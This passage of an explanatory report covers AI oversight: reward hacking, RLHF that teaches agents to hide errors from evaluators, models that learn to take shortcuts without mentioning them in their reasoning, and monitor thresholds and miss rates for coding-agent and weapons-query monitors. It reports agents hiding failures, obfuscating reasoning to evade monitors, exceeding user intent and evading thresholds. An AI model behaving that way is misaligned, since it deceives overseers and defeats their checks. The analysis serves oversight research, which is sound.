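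The theorem therefore shows that nearly every proxy could be hacked by some policy, but not that training will find that policy. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies were hacked in five of nine settings. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy under controlled conditions, then testing the policy before anyone relies on it.

### Human feedback from a partial view

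Developers often train language models on human judgements of which of two responses is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when evaluators see only part of what the system did. They then reward what they believe happened, so training maximises how good the behaviour looks to them.

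In their main example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. An empty log could mean that the agent didn't try or that it failed and hid the error. Suppose the installation works half the time and outcomes have these values to the user: 6 for a working installation, 0 for no attempt, −4 for a failure with a visible error, and −5 for a hidden failure. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure values it at 0.2 × −5 = −1.

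| Policy | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Try, and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Don't try | 0 | −1 |

Training on this evaluator's feedback would teach the agent to hide errors. Even before training, the log doesn't contain enough information to distinguish a hidden failure from no attempt, and training then makes the agent more likely to produce these ambiguous logs. With these values, showing errors would look better to the evaluator only if it believed that at least 80% of empty logs came from hidden failures.

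Lang and colleagues prove that the damage takes at least one of two forms when the evaluator's observations contain no randomness. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. Then

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

If training produces a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher than the best policy's, so either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ that makes the policy look better "deceptive inflation", as when the agent hides errors, and a fall in E⁻ that comes with worse actual performance "overjustification".

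Overjustification can come from an evaluator who is too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation shows no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces long output that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the long output every time. Telling evaluators to be more sceptical can therefore replace hidden failures with unnecessary output.

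If a developer knows what evaluators believe when they see each log, it can sometimes infer what they value from their feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while RLHF corrected for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can't learn, even from unlimited feedback, how differently the evaluator values the two cases.

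These are tiny examples, and real evaluators' beliefs are hard to write down. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values. A more practical option they mention is to combine many judgements from partial views with a few from full views, which take more effort. For the lender, this could mean checking some of the agent's logs against phone records.

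### Written reasoning

A person or another AI system can read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In terms of the bound, seeing the reasoning increases the TV between good and bad behaviour. For example, an agent that skips a call may leave a perfect log but write beforehand in its reasoning that nobody will check.

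Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the opportunity to monitor a model's chain of thought "fragile" and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Training is the main worry. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to cheat without mentioning this in its reasoning. The penalty makes clean-looking reasoning a proxy for honest work, but a model can produce such reasoning and still cheat.

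Google reported a case of this in October 2026. During a small training run not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

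If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts the model didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of shortcuts grew by a quarter during training, but an overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. The number of shortcuts that the model never mentioned quadrupled. The number it mentioned at least once fell by only about 10%, so much of the drop in suspicious words presumably came from mentioning each shortcut less often or less plainly. A monitor that caught every mention would still have caught 64% of shortcuts at the end of training, compared with 89% at the start.

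Google also examined a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although this is only one comparison between small runs.

OpenAI's evidence is more reassuring. The company also accidentally graded written reasoning while training some of its models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitoring. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The two companies' results can both be right, because the effect probably depends on how strong the penalty is and how long it lasts. Nobody has published a threshold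 below which the penalty is safe.

Reasoning can also become less informative without any penalty. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Models that are good at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to may also be better able to leave things out. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

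### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer's trust in written reasoning shouldn't depend on faithfulness alone. Reasoning is faithful if the text reflects the computation behind the answer, and monitorable if some monitor can use it to detect the behaviour in question better than a simple baseline on new cases. The paper argues that evidence for either property doesn't establish the other.

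In one of two case studies, language models looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that was associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The written step of identifying a flaw therefore seemed to correspond to something inside the model that affected its answer.

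They then asked a jury of three AI models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, yet its grade was right only 42% of the time for the main model. Always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Once, it unanimously accepted a claim that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two people who graded the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material probably contained the information needed to grade the analyses, but the jury failed to use it.

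The other case study added a hint from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly identified when the hint had changed a model's answer, but seven different analyses of the network found no compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor was useful even though nobody had shown that the reasoning was faithful.

Both studies are weaker than the argument they support. The effect of intervening on the model's verdicts narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the study of hints, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. But the distinction is sound, and it matters to an overseer deciding what to test. A lender that wants to catch skipped calls should test its monitor on cases where it knows the agent skipped the call, even if it has evidence that the agent's reasoning is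 generally faithful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a metric and three kinds of evaluation for tracking how well monitors do as models and training methods change.

Li and colleagues distinguish raw reasoning from the summaries that some companies release in its place. A summary may leave out hesitation and backtracking that would have alerted a monitor, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Testing a monitor on raw reasoning therefore doesn't show how well a customer's monitor will work on summaries.

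### Keeping the signal out of training

Some developers avoid using written reasoning as a training signal so that it remains useful as evidence, much as a school might avoid teaching to the test so that scores still show what students know. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) present the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

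It is hard to avoid accidentally training against a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this training can make later judgements of the model misleading. Researchers may miss misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional because the reasoning looked innocent. If a developer uses the affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model could inherit the tendency to produce innocent-looking reasoning. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on written reasoning, so the incidents weakened the company's safety case less than they otherwise would have.

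A developer that leaves the reasoning alone can read a plain admission that the model skipped a step but cannot penalise the admission. It has to find shortcuts in some other way, such as with better tests of the finished work, and those tests will miss some. In Google's run, the developer would have lost little by giving up the penalty, since shortcuts became more common despite it. A penalty that did reduce shortcuts would be harder to give up, because the developer would have to weigh fewer shortcuts against a larger share of them going unseen.

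Even if a developer never penalises a model's reasoning during training, choosing which model to release can still put pressure on that reasoning. Suppose a developer compares two finished models. Model A takes shortcuts on 10% of tasks and mentions 90% of them in its reasoning, so the monitor raises an alarm on 9% of tasks. Model B takes shortcuts on 12% of tasks but mentions only half of them, so the alarm rate is 6%. A developer who releases the model with fewer alarms will choose Model B, the worse one. Choosing between two models puts far less pressure on the signal than thousands of training steps would, but the pressure accumulates if the developer keeps adjusting its methods until the alarms stop.

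The lender can watch for this by checking a random sample of cases against evidence that played no part in training or selection. If its agent skips 5% of calls, comparing 600 cases with phone records will find about 30 skipped calls. The lender can then count how many of the 30 the agent reported skipping in its reasoning. A drop from nine in ten to six in ten, about the size of the change in Google's run, would usually be large enough to notice.

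## How should an overseer choose an operating point?

An overseer should set a monitor's alarm threshold by weighing the harm of missed problems against the harm of false alarms, given how often problems occur. Lowering the threshold catches more problems but raises more false alarms, so the overseer faces this choice even when the signal is informative. Similarly, an overseer choosing an explanation has to decide which question the explanation must answer correctly and which properties it can lack.

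The choice is easier at the end of a procedure:

1. Name the decision that the signal will affect.
2. List the properties that this decision needs.
3. Find the theorem that covers those properties, and check whether its assumptions hold.
4. Measure the trade-off on cases like those the system will handle.
5. Set the threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake.

Suppose the lender wants to decide which of its agent's actions a loan officer should check before they take effect. The lender needs few misses and few false alarms, so the relevant theorem is the one showing how the available evidence limits any monitor's accuracy. The theorems about full feature rankings and attributions that survive retraining don't matter here, because the decision requires neither. If the signal were the agent's own stated confidence, the lender would also have to require higher confidence before letting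 an action skip the check, to offset exaggeration.

### Pricing a miss in reviews

To measure the trade-off, the lender can draw the monitor's ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful actions caught (TPR) against the share of harmless actions flagged (FPR) at every threshold. The diagonal represents guessing, and the curve's height above it is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence from harmful and harmless actions.

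Suppose the agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Setting A catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. Setting B catches 70% and flags 0.1%.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Reviews | 10,089 | about 1,070 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 6.5% |

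Setting A takes about 9,019 more reviews and avoids 20 misses, so it is better if avoiding one miss is worth more than about 451 reviews (9,019/20). If a review costs $5, the break-even is about $2,255 per miss.

The lender could also review nothing or everything. Setting B takes about 15 reviews for each harmful action it catches, so if catching one is worth fewer than 15 reviews, the lender should review nothing. Reviewing everything instead of using setting A would catch the last 10 harmful actions but take about 99,000 extra reviews for each one.

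In general, let π be the base rate of harmful actions and m the cost of a miss, measured in reviews. The average cost per action is

π(1 − TPR)m + π × TPR + (1 − π)FPR

and it is lowest where the slope of the ROC curve equals

(1 − π) / [π(m − 1)]

If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, this slope is about 10. The lender should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate raises the share of harmful actions caught by at least 10 points. Moving from setting B to setting A raises that share by about 22 points for each extra point of false alarms, so the move is worthwhile.

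The rule is simpler if the monitor reports a calibrated probability p that an action is harmful. A review then prevents an expected loss of pm and costs 1, so the lender should review every action with p above 1/m, which is 0.1% here. The same kind of comparison gives the break-even probability for approving refusals and the confidence threshold for abstaining.

### How the answer moves with the base rate

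Harmful actions are usually much more common in test sets than in real use, so a probability that is calibrated on the test set can be far too high in practice. Suppose half the test cases are harmful and the monitor gives an action a 90% chance of being harmful. A harmful action is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If only 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful in real use, the chance that this one is harmful is about 0.09%. If missing a harmful action is as bad as doing 1,000 reviews, this action isn't quite worth reviewing.

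The base rate also changes the choice between settings A and B.

| Harmful actions per million | Reviews, setting A | Reviews, setting B | A is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,009 | 1,007 | 4,501 reviews |
| 100 | 10,089 | 1,070 | 451 reviews |
| 1,000 | 10,890 | 1,699 | 46 reviews |
| 10,000 | 18,900 | 7,990 | 5.5 reviews |

In each of the top three rows, setting A takes about 9,000 more reviews than setting B. The extra reviews catch only 2 more harmful actions when there are 10 in a million, but 200 more when there are 1,000 in a million. An overseer with several kinds of task should therefore do this calculation separately for each kind, and accept that some error rates will differ between tasks, as Chouldechova's identity implies.

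### Capping one kind of error

An overseer who can't quantify how bad a miss is can decide how many false alarms to tolerate and catch as many harmful actions as possible within that limit. This is called the Neyman–Pearson approach, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out the best way to do it. The overseer ranks each kind of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under harmful behaviour divided by its probability under harmless behaviour, and flags evidence from the top of the ranking down until reaching the false-alarm limit. This is optimal because flagging the highest-ranked evidence catches the most harmful actions per false alarm.

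In the earlier example, an agent must phone each applicant's employer. If the agent skipped the call, the log entry is missing with probability 30% and present but lacks a contact's name with probability 60%. If it made the call, these probabilities are 10% and 70%. A reviewer who can accept false alarms on 10% of the calls made should flag every missing entry, which catches 30% of skipped calls. A reviewer who can accept 45% should also flag a random half of the entries without a name, which raises the share caught to 60%.

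A cap on false alarms is easy to apply because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. In the example with a million actions, treating every action as harmless would give an estimated false-positive rate of 1.009% for setting A, instead of the true 1%. Measuring the true-positive rate requires known harmful actions, which are much harder to find.

However, every cap implies a judgment about how many reviews one miss is equivalent to. A cap of 0.1% leads to setting B, which is the best of the four options only if a miss is equivalent to between 15 and 451 reviews. If a miss is equivalent to 10,000 reviews, setting B saves about 9,019 reviews but causes harm equivalent to 200,000. An overseer who sets a cap should calculate the equivalence it implies and check whether it is plausible. When a single miss would be catastrophic, it makes more sense to cap the miss rate and do however many reviews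 that requires.

The best cap on the false-positive rate can differ for two users of the same monitor. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious Python packages that ran with a false-positive rate of 0.1% for the public index PyPI. For a large company checking 584 packages used in its products, the researchers chose a threshold that, in tests, caught 90% of malicious packages and flagged 10% of harmless ones. This produced only 1.24 false alarms a day, because the company had far fewer packages to check than PyPI. No attacks occurred during the trial, so the detector's reported accuracy of 97.12% implies a false-positive rate of 2.9%, well below the 10% measured in tests.

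### When costs or base rates are uncertain

The lender only needs to know whether avoiding a miss is worth more or fewer reviews than the break-even number. Suppose there could be anywhere from 50 to 200 harmful actions per million. The break-even is 901 reviews at the low end of that range and 226 at the high end. Setting A is therefore best across the whole range if avoiding a miss is worth more than 901 reviews, and setting B is if it is worth fewer than 226. More research on the base rate is useful only if the value is between 226 and 901 reviews.

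If the lender has to choose anyway, it can use the average of its estimates, because the expected cost of each setting is a straight-line function of the number of harmful actions. Equal chances of 10 and 190 harmful actions per million lead to the same choice as 100 for certain. (This assumes that the cost of a miss doesn't depend on how many there are.)

A lender who doesn't trust any probabilities can instead minimise the largest regret, which is the extra loss from having chosen the wrong setting. Suppose there could be either 10 or 1,000 harmful actions per million, and a miss counts as much as 200 reviews. If there are 10, the loss from choosing A is about 8,600 reviews higher than from choosing B. If there are 1,000, the loss from choosing B is about 30,800 reviews higher than from choosing A. Setting A therefore has the smaller maximum regret. A very unlikely extreme case can determine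 the choice under this method, so the lender should at least be able to explain why 1,000 harmful actions per million is a realistic possibility.

Randomly checking actions that the monitor passed is a poor way to measure misses when harm is this rare. Under setting A, about 1 in 99,000 of those actions is harmful, so the lender would need to check nearly 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting known harmful actions among ordinary ones takes much less work. If the monitor catches 90% of the planted actions and reviewers confirm 90 real harmful actions, the lender can estimate that there were about 100 in total. The estimate will be too low if real harmful actions are harder to detect than planted ones.

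### Reviewers miss things too

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated monitor, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at stake, so people protecting their own systems might do better. But real Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many don't read closely either.

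A lower threshold can therefore catch fewer harmful actions if it wears out the reviewers. Under setting A, reviewers see one harmful action in 112 alarms, compared with one in 15 under setting B. If they recognise 70% of harmful actions under A and 95% under B, they stop 63 under A and between 66 and 67 under B. Setting B is then better even if misses are extremely harmful.

Alarms already overwhelm people in computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or between 2 and 13 a day, were true attacks. When a rule fires too often, security teams often add exceptions to it. Each exception may be sensible, but an attacker may be able to imitate whatever it excludes. For instance, if the exception is for a particular file name, an attacker can easily use that name. An overseer who adds exceptions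 should therefore test the monitor against someone who knows about them.

### Error rates of deployed monitors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of the monitor in Claude Code. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reasons about them before deciding whether to block them. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

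Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common dangerous actions are, which the article doesn't report. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would avoid about 780 false alarms for each additional miss. The miss rate is also imprecise, because it was measured on only 52 cases and is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%.

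Anthropic accepts false alarms at this level partly because each one disrupts little. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every false alarm ended the session, even a 0.4% rate would be too high. At that rate, if false alarms occur independently, an agent taking 250 harmless actions that the monitor checks would have a 63% chance of at least one. An overseer can often do more by making false alarms less disruptive than by searching for a better threshold.

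Miss rates also depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches of code without specifying which ones. Of the 142 actions judged dangerous, 115 went ahead. But 93 of the test's 253 actions never reached the monitor, because Claude Code allows some kinds of action without a check. The monitor missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

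Anthropic used a cap on false alarms for a different monitor, which blocks attempts to get help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes setting the thresholds of several versions so that each flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system, which has two stages, flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier generation. In a previous version, a first stage that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second stage, so the first stage could raise many false alarms without the system refusing many users.

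| Monitor and test | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only, real actions | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, both stages, real actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Claude Code, synthetic data theft | Not applicable | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, commands planted in the tester study | Not applicable | 11% |
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests | 19.8% | 81% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, real traffic | About 0.05% | No comparable rate |

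Cunningham and colleagues measured how hard Constitutional Classifiers++ was to defeat. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't provide the miss rate that the cost formula requires.

OpenAI monitors every use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Inside the company, the monitoring system pages people who can stop the model's work. The technology news site IT Brief UK reported OpenAI's results from an earlier five-month period, when the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the most serious kind. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. These figures show that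 the reviewers' workload is manageable, but the number of alerts doesn't determine the false-alarm rate or the miss rate, and employees can report only what they notice.

### Choosing an explanation by its question

The overseer still chooses which properties of an explanation to give up, even though an explanation has no alarm threshold. The question the explanation is meant to answer usually determines which ones.

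| Question | Suitable method | What the overseer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Would a $10,000 raise change the decision? | Rerun the model with the higher income | A general account of the model |
| Why is this score above average? | SHAP or Integrated Gradients, with the baseline stated | Reliable predictions about changes |
| What could this applicant do to be approved? | A counterfactual, tested on several retrained models | Advice that always changes smoothly |
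| Which features matter in the data? | Attributions averaged over many models, with ties | A full ranking |

Research often starts from the method instead. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to analyse 617 papers on explaining machine learning from three major conferences. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. (The language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of answers, so these percentages are approximate.)

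### When tests of faithfulness disagree

After choosing a method, an overseer still needs to test whether its explanations are faithful, and common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for each pair of three popular metrics. Two of them evaluate a list of features given as the reason for an output. Sufficiency measures how much the model's score falls when only the listed features remain, so a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when those features are removed, so a larger fall is better.

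Suppose a model scores an applicant's refusal at 90%, and the relevant features are high debts, a low income and a large loan request. The loan request matters only when combined with the low income.

| Proposed reason | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 50% | 80% | 40 points | 10 points |
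| Income | 30% | 50% | 60 points | 40 points |

Debts are the more faithful reason by sufficiency, but income is by comprehensiveness. Neither metric is mistaken, because debts alone do more than income alone to produce a refusal, while removing the low income would do more to help this applicant.

The third metric, infidelity, tests attributions that estimate how much the output changes per unit change in each feature. It multiplies these estimates by random changes to the input to predict the change in output, then averages the squared error. The result depends on which changes one tries. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stay flat. At x = 2, changes smaller than 1 don't affect the output, so an attribution of 0 per unit is perfect. But if the change takes x to 0, the output falls by 1 over 2 units, and the perfect attribution is ½ per unit.

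Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness, a common requirement, is incomplete until an overseer specifies which inputs to compare, what counts as agreement between the explanation and the model, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can justify some of these choices. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure for writing refusal notices. The procedure picks the set of reasons with the highest average contribution under a version of SHAP. Some parts of it are supported by the legal setting, but its mathematical properties don't justify the rest.

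*Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions* (Decker and Tresp, 2026) introduces an index of how much two criteria conflict on a given input, and a method for finding where in an attribution the conflict is concentrated. The method, generalized eigen-analysis, takes two quadratic measures and finds the directions in which one is largest relative to the other. Decker and Tresp tested the index and the method on image classifiers. If the index is low for the lender's cases, the choice of metric hardly matters for them, but a high index doesn't show which metric is right.

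Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree, since popular ones correlate only weakly. This is sensible when an explanation has many possible uses. When it has only one use, the overseer should choose the metric that matches the claim being made, and do so before seeing the results. Otherwise a lender could try ten metrics and report the one that makes its explanations look best.

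### Legal duties to explain

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the text and purpose of US law require the "principal reasons" in a lender's refusal notice to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. The law therefore requires some kind of faithfulness, but it doesn't specify a measure, such as sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

The EU's AI Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Four of its articles are especially relevant to explanation and oversight:

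| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it |
| 26 | The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
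| 86 | The organisation using the system must give people significantly affected by a decision, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The first three don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

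Article 86's start date is less clear. The amended list of dates, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, doesn't postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. A refused applicant may therefore be unable to rely on it before December 2027. Article 50 separately requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. That duty already applies, but it doesn't require any explanation of the system's output.

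Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly give the EU more time. The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, so companies still have no official standard for how transparent a system must be.

In *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, Guo, Wu and Yiu examine six sets of rules, including the AI Act, and argue that present methods can't satisfy such duties at all for language models in finance. They point out that the computation needed for exact SHAP values doubles with each additional token, that LIME's rankings change between runs on the same input, and that written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer. In one experiment, only 1 of 426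 biased outputs acknowledged the feature that had biased it. They call current practice "regulatory compliance theater" and want either much better methods or limits on the use of language models.

Another view is that the duties require only useful information. The AI Act refers to appropriate use and meaningful explanations, not to complete faithfulness or to rankings that survive retraining. The EU's Court of Justice read the data protection regulation in a similar way in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a refused phone contract. It held that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It also suggested that it could be sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which a lender can find out by rerunning its model.

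The second view fits the wording of the AI Act better, and the impossibility theorems don't show that such duties are impossible to meet. But useful information still has to be true. If a lender's notice names income as the main reason because of a SHAP ranking, when a higher income would have changed nothing, it could mislead the applicant even if it is clearly written. The difficulty of computing exact SHAP values is a weak objection, since the law doesn't require SHAP. The evidence that written reasoning leaves out real influences is a stronger objection, and a good reason not to use a language model's own account as the explanation for refusing a loan.

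### Who chooses, and what they should disclose

The person who sets the threshold should count everyone's losses. Suppose a review costs $5, and a wrongful refusal costs the lender $500 in lost profit and the applicant $4,500. A lender that counts only its own loss will review refusals with at least a 1% chance of being wrong. Counting both losses lowers that threshold to 0.1%. Engineers can measure the ROC curve, but assigning a dollar value to a missed wrongful refusal requires a judgement about people's interests. Senior managers should make that judgement openly, and a regulator should set a minimum value where applicants bear most of the harm.

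An outsider can check the choice only if the overseer discloses enough to repeat the calculation. The disclosure includes both error rates, the type and number of cases used to measure them, the assumed base rate, the implied harm of a miss, and how many planted problems the reviewers caught. For an explanation, it includes the question being answered, the baseline, and the faithfulness metric chosen in advance.

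Caraker and colleagues interpret Article 13(3)(b)(ii) of the AI Act as also requiring providers to disclose unstable feature rankings, and they offer a template for doing so. The provision covers known circumstances that affect a system's expected accuracy and robustness. (The paper describes it as covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but those belong to the next point in the article.) Their interpretation is most plausible where the ranking is part of what the provider sells, because the predictions can be accurate and robust even when the ranking is unstable. Either way, disclosure would be useful to a lender that relies on those rankings in its refusal letters.

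As an exception to public disclosure, the overseer should share the exact alarm threshold with auditors but not with the public or the agent. Someone who knows the threshold and can query the monitor can adjust a harmful action until its score falls just below it.
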